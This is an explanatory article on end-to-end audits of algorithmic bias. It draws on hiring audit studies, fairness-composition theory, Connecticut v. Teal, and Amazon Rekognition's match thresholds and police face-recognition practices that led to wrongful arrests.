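# End-to-end auditing of algorithmic systems: measuring bias in actual rather than optimal conditions of use

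## What an end-to-end audit is

An end-to-end audit of an algorithmic system measures bias across the whole process, from the data that enters a tool to the decision a person receives. It covers the tool, the settings under which an institution runs it, the staff who read its output and the rules they follow. Police forces, courts, hospitals, welfare offices and employers all use software that scores, ranks or matches people. Most audits of such software are component audits, which test only the software. An auditor feeds it test cases and compares the scores or errors across groups by race, sex or age. The result holds for the conditions the auditor arranged, which may differ a good deal from those in a police station or a hiring office.

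In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) suggested that audits might be most meaningful when they assess bias in "actual, not optimal, conditions of end-to-end use". They drew on the audit study, a method social scientists have used for decades to measure discrimination in housing and hiring.

### Audit studies of housing and hiring

Audit studies began as activist research. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups had no civil rights statute to invoke, so they worked with researchers to gather persuasive evidence. In "community self-surveys," residents collected the data themselves. By the 1970s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development was sponsoring large studies in which testers looked for homes, and these documented discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country. An audit study is a field experiment. Researchers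 send out applicants who match in everything but one characteristic, usually race or sex, and record how real landlords or employers treat each of them. If the applicants are well matched, any difference in treatment can be attributed to that characteristic.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, described three problems with using pairs of human testers. The two testers differ in ways that training can't remove, they know what the study is for and may act accordingly, and the expense keeps the number of pairs so low that one bad match can drive the result. In 2001 and 2002, the two economists instead answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, usually sending two stronger and two weaker ones to each. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a name such as Lakisha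 Washington or Jamal Jones and the other a name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

Résumés with white names drew a callback, meaning an invitation to interview, 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. That is 50% more callbacks for white names, or a third fewer for African-American names. (Vecchione and colleagues overstate the gap by reporting that Black applicants were about 50% less likely to hear back.) A better résumé raised the rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American names, an increase small enough to be chance. The callback gap has persisted since then. *Do black lives matter to employers?*, an experiment with entry-level applicants in Boston and Philadelphia, found rates of 24.5% for white applicants and 17.9% for Black applicants before the killing of George Floyd.

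Random assignment makes such results hard to explain away, but they are narrow in scope. Bertrand and Mullainathan called their own outcome measure crude because it counted interview invitations, while applicants care about getting the job and what it pays. They also answered only newspaper advertisements, which leaves out jobs people find through friends and relatives.

### The thin slice

Vecchione and colleagues call this a "thin slice" view of where discrimination can occur. Researchers have decent reasons to accept this limited view. They control every word of a résumé and can send thousands, whereas an interview with a tester takes up an employer's time and may displace a genuine candidate. But callbacks are an adequate proxy for job offers only if employers don't discriminate after the callback.

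Hiring discrimination continues after the callback. Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2020), in *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination*, pooled the 12 available field experiments on race and ethnicity that followed applications through to the job offer, out of more than 100 in the literature. Across more than 13,000 applications, majority applicants received 53% more callbacks and 145% more job offers than comparable minority applicants. *Racial discrimination in employment today* (2026), which quotes the detailed results, reports that among applicants who reached the interview, the majority group still received about 50% more offers. Because an applicant has to pass both stages, the gaps multiply. A ratio of 1.53 at each stage gives about 2.34 overall, close to the 2.45 measured in the pooled studies. With only 12 studies, the overall estimate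 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.68 to 3.57), but the difference between the callback ratio and the overall offer ratio is statistically significant.

Theory did not clearly predict this. *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2018), an earlier draft of the same work, gives arguments on both sides. There might be little further discrimination after the callback, because the employers most inclined to discriminate should already have rejected minority applicants, and an interview gives an employer facts about the individual that could displace assumptions about the group. But race is more obvious in person than from a name, and the supervisor who makes the offer may not be the person who chose the interviewees. The published study also found that discrimination before the callback correlates only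 weakly with discrimination after it (r = 0.21). This matters for any audit of a process with several stages, because an auditor who has measured the early stage carefully still knows little about the late one.

### The framing trap

Software tests cover only a small part of the system in which the software is used. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use the term "framing trap" for the error of modeling only part of a system when fairness is meant to hold over all of it. They describe three frames of increasing width. The algorithmic frame covers the model and how accurately it maps inputs to labels, and fairness cannot be defined within it. The data frame also allows scrutiny of the inputs and labels themselves, and most formal fairness measures belong here. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the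 output.

Their example is a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. Its maker might promise that, at certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some figure. But a judge decides whether to release the person, set bail or order detention, so the promise depends on the judge following the tool's recommendations. A judge who follows them only some of the time in effect moves the cut-offs, which weakens the guarantee. If the judge departs from them more readily in some types of case than in others, the guarantee may not hold at all.

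Vecchione and colleagues warn auditors that a fair component can move bias to a later, more opaque stage, as when a hiring manager receives a "fair" list of candidates and then chooses from it. They also observe that tools are often judged fair on best-case assumptions about their use, and that these assumptions often fail. For example, Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed about a face recognition test because the company's recommended threshold was different from the default. Police departments have run composite sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes through such software, and judges follow risk scores inconsistently.

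These examples show that best-case assumptions can fail, but not how often they fail or whether bias grows or shrinks as a result. Vecchione and colleagues also do not supply a procedure.

The wider view is also somewhat less rigorous, as they acknowledge. A classic audit study varies race and holds everything else constant. Many algorithmic tools do not take race or sex as an input, so most auditors compare how real groups fare, with all their differences in schooling and work history. A gap between groups can then have several explanations, and its size depends on who was in the sample. Vecchione and colleagues cite an audit of an automated job assessment from the company HireVue, which found no bias but gave no details of the test data, so an outsider cannot tell whether the finding would hold for a particular employer's applicants.

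Audits neglect people partly because of how researchers have defined the field. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 algorithm audits and excluded nine studies of how people experience or perceive an algorithm, because their subject was "human behavior, not machine behavior". That rule is sensible for a review of machine behaviour, but an end-to-end audit needs to cover both.

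### The chain and its vocabulary

An invented example will fix the terms. A university uses software that watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags suspected cheating. Six links connect the webcam to the student's record:

input → settings → model output → human reading → decision → consequence

The input is the video, which may be sharp or dim. The settings include the suspicion score at which the software raises a flag. The model output is the score and any flag. An invigilator reads that output, with or without watching the clip, and decides whether to send the student to a disciplinary hearing. The consequence may be a void mark, or a month of worry before the panel clears the student. A component audit ends at the model output, and the tester usually chooses the input and settings.

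| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component audit | A test of the model or tool alone, without the people and rules that surround it in use | Researchers run 5,000 stored videos through the software and compare flags by skin colour |
| End-to-end audit | A measurement of bias over the whole chain from input to final decision or outcome, including the people and institutions involved | Researchers follow 5,000 real exams and compare who ends up in a hearing |
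| Conditions of use | The inputs, settings, users, workload and rules under which a tool operates | Cheap webcams, and one invigilator for 300 students |
| Optimal conditions | The conditions of use that the maker recommends or the tester arranges | Even lighting, and an invigilator with a day's training |
| Threshold | The score above which a tool reports a match, raises a flag or recommends an action | The software flags every score above 70 |
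| False positive rate | Of the people whom a perfect tool would leave alone, the share that this tool flags | It flags 40 of 1,000 honest students: 4% |
| Selection rate | The share of a group that receives a given decision | Invigilators send 12 of 400 evening students to a hearing: 3% |
| Impact ratio | One group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate | Day students' rate is 1.5% and evening students' 3%, so the day students' ratio is 0.5 |
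| Override | A human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation | An invigilator watches the clip and dismisses the flag |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking | An invigilator refers every flagged student and watches no clips |

How to interpret the impact ratio depends on whether selection is a benefit or a burden. When people are selected for a job interview, a low ratio indicates that a group is losing out. When they are selected for a hearing or an investigation, the worst-off group is the one with the highest selection rate, and its ratio is 1 by definition.

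### Two senses of "end-to-end"

Auditors also use "end-to-end" for work that finishes before a tool reaches anyone. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed an internal audit that covers a company's whole development process. At each stage, a team of employees produces documents and checks decisions against the company's declared principles. The findings can lead the company to abandon the product. The team can see training data and intermediate models that outsiders almost never see, and it can act before the product has harmed anybody. But it can only forecast how a caseworker or a police officer will handle the output, because the tool is not yet in use. The audit that Vecchione and colleagues have in mind starts once a tool is in use and follows its output to the people it affects.

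Marsh uses the phrase even more broadly in *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, written for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. There it covers the entire supply chain of an AI product, including the pay of the workers who label harmful content and the energy and water used in training.

Gemma Galdón-Clavell, director of the auditing firm Eticas, defines a socio-technical audit as "an end-to-end inquiry into how a system ..." (Computer Weekly, *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits*). The inquiry runs from the choice of training data to the point where a person handles the algorithmic decision or is otherwise affected by it. Shea Brown, who heads another auditing firm, BABL AI, told the same conference that most of the risk his firm finds lies where the algorithm interacts with a person. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a count,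 but it fits the hiring evidence. Galdón-Clavell also wrote an auditing method for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The method (EDPB, 2024) divides a system's life into training, operation, and the decision with its impact, and auditors who follow it examine the system as actually implemented.

Few audits are end-to-end. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. In late 2024, they screened 4,259 documents themselves and found 58 on audits that examine the model's connections with other components, people or systems. Nearly two-thirds of these propose an approach instead of applying an existing one. Some are presented as system audits but report only model-level figures such as sensitivity.

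*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) applies the definition to Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The hiring chain has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns an analyst, and the analyst turns the vacancy into filters and keywords and searches a commercial platform called TalentClue. The platform returns profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews and decides. Over the whole chain, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger differences appeared at the shortlisting stage. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.786, just under the 0.80 that American regulators use as a benchmark for adverse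 impact. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 1.032 for part-time jobs.

Galdón-Clavell presents the overall figure, which shows no gap, as what a model-only audit would have reported. That is imprecise, because getting from registration to hiring already involves the analysts and the employers. A single number for the whole process can hide gaps at particular stages and in particular kinds of job, so an end-to-end audit has to measure the stages as well as the total.

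The Barcelona case also shows how hard it is to observe both ends of the process. The vendor did not disclose its matching logic. The agency kept no record of the keywords and did not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist, so even the hiring figure is uncertain. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience. Galdón-Clavell therefore makes no causal claim. The gaps could come from the pool of candidates, the platform's filtering or the analysts' choices, and the records are too limited to separate these explanations.

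## How a fair tool can produce an unfair outcome

A tool's output and the final decision are separate events, and a basic rule of probability connects them. Let A be a person's group, S the tool's output and D the final decision, with D = 1 when the institution selects the person, for instance for an interview or an investigation. Then for any group a:

P(D=1 | A=a) = Σₛ P(S=s | A=a) · P(D=1 | S=s, A=a)

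The left side is the group's selection rate over the whole process. The right side sums over every output the tool can give. The output rate, P(S=s | A=a), is the share of the group that gets output s, such as a "high risk" label. The action rate, P(D=1 | S=s, A=a), is the share of those people whom the institution then selects. The equation is the law of total probability, so it holds for every tool and institution, whatever people's reasons for their decisions.

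A component audit of selection rates measures the output rate. It can't measure the action rate, which depends on what people do with the software's output. Action rates can differ between groups because staff treat the same score differently for different people. But a gap in action rates doesn't prove prejudice, because it can also arise when staff apply one standard to everybody and use other evidence, such as a case file, that differs between the groups.

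An auditor measures the output rate on particular inputs at a particular threshold, so the rate can also change when either of those does. If the university with the exam software buys cheaper webcams or lowers the threshold from 70 to 50, the software will probably flag more students. The increase may be larger for one group than for another, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Three worked examples

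Recruiters can create a gap between groups even when a hiring tool selects from both at the same rate. For example, a tool receives 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and shortlists 200 from each. Both selection rates are 20%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. Recruiters, who see only the shortlist, then interview 50% of the shortlisted applicants from one group and 35% from the other. With 100 interviews for the first group and 70 for the second, the selection rates are now 10% and 7%, and the impact ratio falls to 0.7.

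The same thing can happen when recruiters treat both groups alike. Suppose the tool also labels each shortlisted applicant "strong" or "fair", and recruiters interview 60% of the strong applicants and 20% of the fair ones, whatever their group. If one group's 200 shortlisted applicants include 150 strong and 50 fair, and the other's include 50 strong and 150 fair, the groups get 100 and 60 interviews. An auditor who counted only shortlisted applicants would again report a ratio of 1.0. S has to include everything staff see, including the labels and the order of the list.

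**Reviewers can create a gap.** The equation also works for errors if it is applied only to people whom a perfect tool would not flag. Suppose a fraud tool has a false positive rate of 10% in two groups, so it wrongly flags 100 of every 1,000 honest people in each. Reviewers then clear 80% of the false alarms in the first group and 60% in the second, which leaves 20 and 40 people under suspicion, or 2% and 4%. Review has lowered the error rate in both groups, but the second group's rate is now twice the first's.

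Reviewers can also remove a disparity in a tool's errors. If a tool has false positive rates of 10% for one group and 20% for another, a component audit would rightly report the disparity. But if reviewers clear 50% of the false alarms in the first group and 75% in the second, both groups end up with a rate of 5%. Reviewers can do this without knowing anyone's group, because the tool's extra mistakes may be easy to spot, as when it confuses two people with similar names. The second group still bears a greater burden, because 200 of every 1,000 honest people in it go through a review, compared with 100 in the first.

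Researchers have found that gaps between groups can widen or narrow when people use an algorithmic tool. AI assistance widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin among primary care doctors diagnosing skin disease. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers narrowed a racial gap in a child-abuse tool's recommendations.

### Fairness under composition

Theorists have asked more generally whether a process is fair if every step in it is fair. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) modelled hiring as an interview stage followed by a job offer, and found that advantages at the two stages multiply. If qualified minority candidates are three times as likely as qualified majority candidates to get an interview, but a third as likely to get the job once interviewed, the two effects cancel. In their example, a company has 90 majority and 10 minority applicants,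 interviews 20 people and hires two. The expected hires are 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants, or 2% of each group.

The multiplication depends on both stages judging people by the same standard. An interview panel may look for good résumés, even though the job requires certain skills. Someone can have the skills and a poor résumé because nobody showed them how to write one. If this is more common in one group, a company can treat people with good résumés equally at the first stage and good interviewees equally at the second, and still lose more capable people from that group.

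Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved broader results using a definition called individual fairness. It requires a measure, from 0 to 1, of how different any two people are for the task at hand. A classifier is fair if any two people's chances of selection differ by no more than this measure. Two equally qualified applicants, for example, must have equal chances.

In one example, a university admits ten students with identical academic records. Two can pay through family money or a private scholarship, five need help with a quarter of the tuition, and three need all of it. The financial aid office has a limited budget, so it offers each student a full package with the same probability p. Admissions and the aid office both treated the students equally, but if p is one half, the two who can already pay will certainly attend, while the other eight each have a 50%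 chance.

Combining decisions can also widen a difference that was acceptable in each decision alone. Suppose two students apply to two colleges that admit in the same way, and their chances of admission at each are p and q, with p the larger. The gap between their chances of getting in somewhere is (p − q)(2 − p − q), which exceeds the original gap whenever p and q add up to less than 1. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.01, their chances of getting in somewhere are 0.75 and about 0.02, so the gap grows from 0.49 to 0.73. Dwork and Ilvento use this to prove that for any task in which some people differ partially, there are fair classifiers whose combination is unfair.

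Equal group acceptance rates can become unequal in the same way. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance, while in the other group half have a 100% chance and half have 50%. A single round accepts 75% of each group. After two rounds, the share with at least one acceptance is 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second. Dwork and Ilvento regard this as something of a technicality, because no two individuals' chances of acceptance have moved further apart, but an auditor who compared group rates would record a new gap.

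These theorems prove that unfair combinations exist, but not how common they are. Some combinations stay fair. For example, if an admissions process is fair and already gives every student at least an even chance of getting in somewhere, it stays fair when another fair college is added that also gives each student at least an even chance. Parts that look unfair can also form a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento therefore warn that tests of components alone are "insufficient to safely draw either positive or negative conclusions" about the system.

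Later stages often compare people with whoever else got through, which adds to the unfairness. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of a company that picks a team and later promotes its best performer. Every candidate may have a fair chance of joining a team, and the promotion may go fairly to the strongest member. But if the company nearly always puts minority candidates on teams with a more qualified majority colleague, their chances of promotion drop sharply. A manager could do this to hold them back, or with the good intention of giving each of them a mentor. Even with only two such stages, the unfairness can be arbitrarily large, and an auditor who checks each stage separately will miss it.

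Comparing totals can also miss unfairness within a group. Dwork and Ilvento describe a website with one advertising slot, for which a recruiter and a seller of household goods compete. The recruiter bids equally for qualified men and women, but the seller outbids it for many women, especially new mothers, so fewer women see the job advertisement. The recruiter responds by bidding more for women, who then see the advertisement as often as men overall. But the extra views go to women without small children, and an end-to-end audit by sex would not detect that new mothers still rarely see it.

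### Connecticut v. Teal and the "bottom line"

American courts had already faced this problem with a paper test. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1982, four Black employees of the state's welfare department had worked as supervisors for almost two years on provisional promotions. The first step to keeping those posts was a written exam, which they failed. The state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to soften the test's effect on Black candidates, who scored on average 6.7 percentage points lower than white candidates.

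The four sued. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 people from the list of those who had passed. Managers considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. The appeals court said they also ran what amounted to an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
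|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Connecticut argued that the last row, its "bottom line", was a complete defence. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against job discrimination, forbids employers to classify staff in ways that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that the law protects each employee, so an employer cannot make up for an unjustified barrier by treating other members of the same group well. The Court did not rule the test unlawful, and Connecticut could still try to show that it measured skills a supervisor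 needs.

Justice Lewis Powell based his dissent on the fact that the four had alleged disparate impact. In such a claim, plaintiffs use group figures to show that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others, and they do not have to prove intent. Powell argued that plaintiffs who use group figures from one step cannot stop the employer from answering with group figures for the whole process, and those figures favoured Black candidates. Most lower courts that had directly considered the question agreed with him. He predicted that employers would drop tests or turn to quotas.

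The majority has the better argument about the four plaintiffs. The test stopped them from being promoted, and the promotion figures contain no information about whether it measured anything relevant to the job. Powell's prediction about quotas is harder to judge, but one of his footnotes raises a problem for auditors. An employer could drop the pass mark and make the test score one part of a single overall judgement. There would then be no separate barrier to challenge, and Connecticut could have promoted far fewer Black candidates without liability for disparate impact. Many scoring tools are used this way, as one consideration among several.

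Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the 0.80 benchmark, federal agencies would not usually act against one component of a selection process if the whole process showed no adverse impact, but individuals could still sue. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said in its announcement that the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. But the opinion does not change Title VII itself or end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

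### What one kind of audit implies about the other

A component audit can determine whether outcomes are fair when software alone makes the decision and the inputs and settings in use match those in the test. In that case, a fixed rule turns outputs into actions in the same way for everyone. When people decide whether to act on the output, equal output rates guarantee equal outcomes only if people also act on those outputs at equal rates across groups.

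A gap in the tool's output can limit the final decisions, though it does not prove a gap in them. If recruiters see only the applicants whom the tool shortlists, and it shortlists 5% of a group, they can interview at most 5% of that group. Bower and colleagues similarly point out that a company that interviews only one or two minority candidates can hire them all and still hire too few. Reviewers can clear a false flag because the case reaches them, but they never see a good applicant whom the tool left out.

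An end-to-end audit that finds a gap does not show that the tool is biased, because recruiters or reviewers may have created the gap. An equal result does not show that the tool is unbiased either, because biases can cancel out even within a single model. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the group totals match even though individuals are judged by different rules.

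Equal error rates can also become unequal when working conditions change. In the earlier example, reviewers cleared 50% of false alarms in one group and 75% in the other, which brought both groups' rates to 5%. If their caseload doubles and they clear only 25% in either group, the rates become 7.5% and 15%. The earlier end-to-end audit would not have revealed this risk, but a component audit would have shown the underlying disparity even before the caseload grew.

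Outcomes drifted at the Barcelona employment agency, where Galdón-Clavell found that the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, which alone would have cut the gap to a little over three points. The rest of the change is unexplained, and an auditor's verdict would have depended heavily on the year of the audit.

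*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) presents a method for finding the stage at which a gap enters and applies it to software that moderates online content. The audit tests for differences between language groups at three stages, using the same standard of statistical significance at each. The auditor needs logged data and labels that show which decisions were correct, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. The same method can work for a process that includes people, as long as the institution records both what the tool showed its staff and what they decided.

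## Amazon Rekognition and the default threshold

Amazon Rekognition is an image-analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. It can compare a photo of a face with a stored collection of faces and give each pair a similarity score from 0 to 100. The software leaves out pairs that score below a threshold, which the customer can set. In 2018, the default threshold was 80%.

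In July of that year, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested the software at this default. Its staff built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it with public photos of all 535 members of Congress. According to the ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, the search wrongly matched 28 members with people in the arrest photos. The test cost $12.33. The ACLU of Northern California, which ran the test, had an independent expert verify the results.

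The 28 falsely matched members made up 5.2% of Congress. Eleven of them (39%) were people of colour, who held about 20% of the seats. About 10% of members of colour were falsely matched, compared with 4% of other members. If the errors had fallen on members at random, 11 or more of the 28 would have been people of colour only about 1.5% of the time. (The ACLU's list of names appears to include 12 Black or Hispanic members, and the probability of 12 or more is about 0.5%.) Chance is an unlikely explanation, but 28 errors are too few to measure the gap well. The 95% confidence interval for the share of false matches that involved people of colour runs from about 24% to 58%.

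The arrest photos may also explain part of the gap. Matt Wood, who helped lead machine learning at AWS, argued that a mugshot database can be skewed, Gizmodo reported. If people of colour were overrepresented in the database, members of Congress of colour had more lookalikes in it, and a model with equal error rates per comparison could still have matched them more often. The ACLU did not publish the racial make-up of its database. But police do search mugshots, so a skewed database is one of their actual conditions of use, and the false matches it produces harm people even if the model's error rates are equal.

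The ACLU's test shows what might happen if an officer photographed an innocent person and checked for an arrest record. When detectives search with an image from a crime scene, the person at risk of a false match is someone whose mugshot is already in the database, and the ACLU did not measure that risk. It also did not measure how often the software finds the right person, or what an officer would do with a match.

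### Amazon's reply

Amazon objected to the 80% threshold. In its first statement, which Inverse published in full in *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, the company said 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals but not for identifying individuals. For law enforcement, it said, "we guide customers to set a threshold of at least 95% or higher". It added that customers almost always use the software to narrow the field, and that people then review the results.

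Amazon recommended a higher figure the next day. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) wrote of law enforcement matches, "we continue to recommend that customers do not use less than 99%," and said that police should treat a match as one input among others. The word "continue" seems inconsistent with the previous day's statement, which gave a lower figure.

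Amazon also reran the test at 99%, against a database of 850,000 faces, and reported no misidentifications. According to GeekWire, Wood said that false positives were to be expected at 80%, and that people "should not throw away the oven" because someone might set the wrong temperature and burn the pizza.

Amazon's rerun is good evidence that the threshold matters. Its database was 34 times the size of the ACLU's, which gave the software many more chances to find a lookalike. But a strict threshold also hides correct matches, and Amazon gave no figure for those. For example, a slide from the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, shows a correct match that scored 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden.

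Jacob Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU, answered that Amazon had in effect admitted that its product was "dangerous out of the box". He pointed out that Rekognition had a single default for all customers and that Amazon did not ask them what they were using the product for. The ACLU noted that Amazon's website also showed an 80% score in an example of verifying users by their faces. In June 2017, Amazon and Washington County jointly published instructions for searching arrest photos with the threshold at 85%, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*.

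### The settings police used

Public evidence about real settings came almost entirely from Washington County, the only police client that Amazon had acknowledged by early 2019, and it does not fit either side's test. Route Fifty (2017) described the county's system as matching faces with "no less than 80 percent accuracy", apparently confusing a threshold with an accuracy rate. But when Gizmodo asked about Amazon's 99% rule in 2019, the sheriff's spokesperson replied, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold."

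The county's system instead returned the five most similar faces, however low their scores, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *About-Face*. Deputies did not see the scores, according to a Washington Post investigation that Business Insider summarised. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* cites the Post's count of over 1,000 searches by more than 150 officers in 2018.

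| Threshold | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| 80% | Rekognition's default in 2018, and the ACLU's test |
| 85% | Instructions by Amazon and Washington County, June 2017 |
| At least 95% | Amazon's statement of 26 July 2018 |
| 99% | Wood's post of 27 July 2018, and Amazon's rerun |
| None | Washington County's searches, as its spokesperson described them in 2019 |

At most one of five different people on a list can be the suspect. A thousand searches therefore showed deputies at least 4,000 wrong faces, which the deputies alone had to rule out. The sheriff's office said it had never regarded the results as matches, and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. Gizmodo found no evidence of abuse, but there are no published figures on how often deputies picked the wrong face, or whether they did so more often for one group than another. Without those figures,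 nobody can say whether the county's searches were biased.

### User error or product design

In its defence, Amazon treats a low threshold as the customer's mistake. This has some merit, because no single threshold suits every use. AWS's 2024 guidance, *Rekognition face matching*, gives example thresholds of 95 for verifying identity and 80 for finding people in photos and videos. AWS lets customers decide what counts as a match and advises them to choose a threshold by testing the software on labelled pairs of their own images, which a police force could do.

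A company that wants customers to use a particular setting can also make it the default, ask about the purpose when an account is set up, or block lower settings for certain uses. In 2018, Amazon did none of these for the threshold it recommended to police. Its manual did allow police to use thresholds below 99% for tasks that benefit from more candidates, such as finding missing persons. A source familiar with the Washington County system told Gizmodo that deputies used it in cases from theft to homicide. Amazon did not train the investigators directly.

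Amazon also accepted that police were not following its recommended 99% threshold once this became public. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that it was not irresponsible for police to use the product without that threshold. According to POGO, Amazon had helped the county design its system, and an AWS spokesman spoke well of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". The company then went back to recommending 99%.

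It seems fair to blame the user when the maker gave a clear instruction beforehand, the user could reasonably have followed it, and the maker did not encourage or condone ignoring it. Washington County's use of a list of five does not meet these conditions. The sheriff's office shares responsibility because it chose to work that way, but the list was part of the product as Amazon supplied and defended it.

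An auditor can measure the racial gap without deciding who is to blame for it, by running the same photos through the software at thresholds of 80%, 95% and 99%, and again with a list of five possible matches, and reporting the gap each time. Outsiders do not know how many customers use each setting, and Amazon declined to tell Gizmodo whether it tracks this.

### Sketches, edited photos and lookalikes

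Even a strict threshold is only useful if the submitted image shows the suspect. Amazon's best published figures come from tests by the laboratory iBeta, which used well-lit photos with no blur and nothing covering the face, split into six groups by skin tone and sex. According to AWS, with the threshold at 95, the software correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of non-matching pairs in every group, which leaves up to 1.2 errors per million comparisons. A single search of 25,000 mugshots makes 25,000 comparisons, so at that rate about 3 searches in 100 would still produce a false match, and probably more with worse images.

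Police have submitted much worse images. In April 2017, a camera in a New York drugstore recorded a man apparently stealing beer, but the picture was pixelated and his face was partly hidden. The police department's face recognition system returned no useful matches. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the unit searched with photos of Harrelson, chose a candidate from the results, and passed the name on. Officers eventually arrested that person for petty theft. The same unit used a photo of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for assault.

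New York detectives also edited photos. They replaced closed eyes with open ones, mirrored half a face to make a whole one, and merged photos of two people who looked alike. In one example from a police presentation, they searched Google for a "Black Male Model" and pasted the model's lips over a suspect's open mouth. The software cannot separate the original parts of a face from the additions, so it might give a 95% score to an image in which only 60% of the face belongs to the suspect. Raising the threshold to 99% would not solve this problem.

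At least half a dozen American police departments allowed searches with sketches of suspects. In 2013, researchers tested commercial software that returned 200 candidates from a database of 10,000 photos. The right person was among the 200 in 4.1% to 6.7% of searches, depending on the type of sketch. Picking 200 photos at random would succeed 2% of the time. A human reviewer can do little to correct such a search, because they have only the sketch to compare with the candidates.

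Washington County used sketches too, and AWS featured one in a presentation about the county's system. Business Insider reported that Amazon told the Washington Post that using sketches did not break its rules, but that it expected police to "pay close attention to the confidence" of any match. The county's deputies did not see the confidence scores, so they could not have done this.

### Arrests after a match

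Many police departments call a match an "investigative lead" and require further evidence before an arrest, but that evidence can depend on the match itself. New York officers once texted a witness a single photo from a face search, asked, "Is this the guy…?" and made the arrest after the witness said yes. In another case, they put a man in a lineup solely because of a search result, and a witness picked him out. A face search finds people who resemble the suspect, so a witness is more likely to misidentify an innocent person it returns than one chosen at random.

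By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years had been linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The Florida man is suing several law enforcement agencies (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). A separate suit against police in Reno, Nevada, concerns a match from a private security system, and the department's liability may depend on how it trained its officers (Burt, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, 2026).

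In one of the most serious cases, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. She spent about six months in jail. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million over the face recognition error. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

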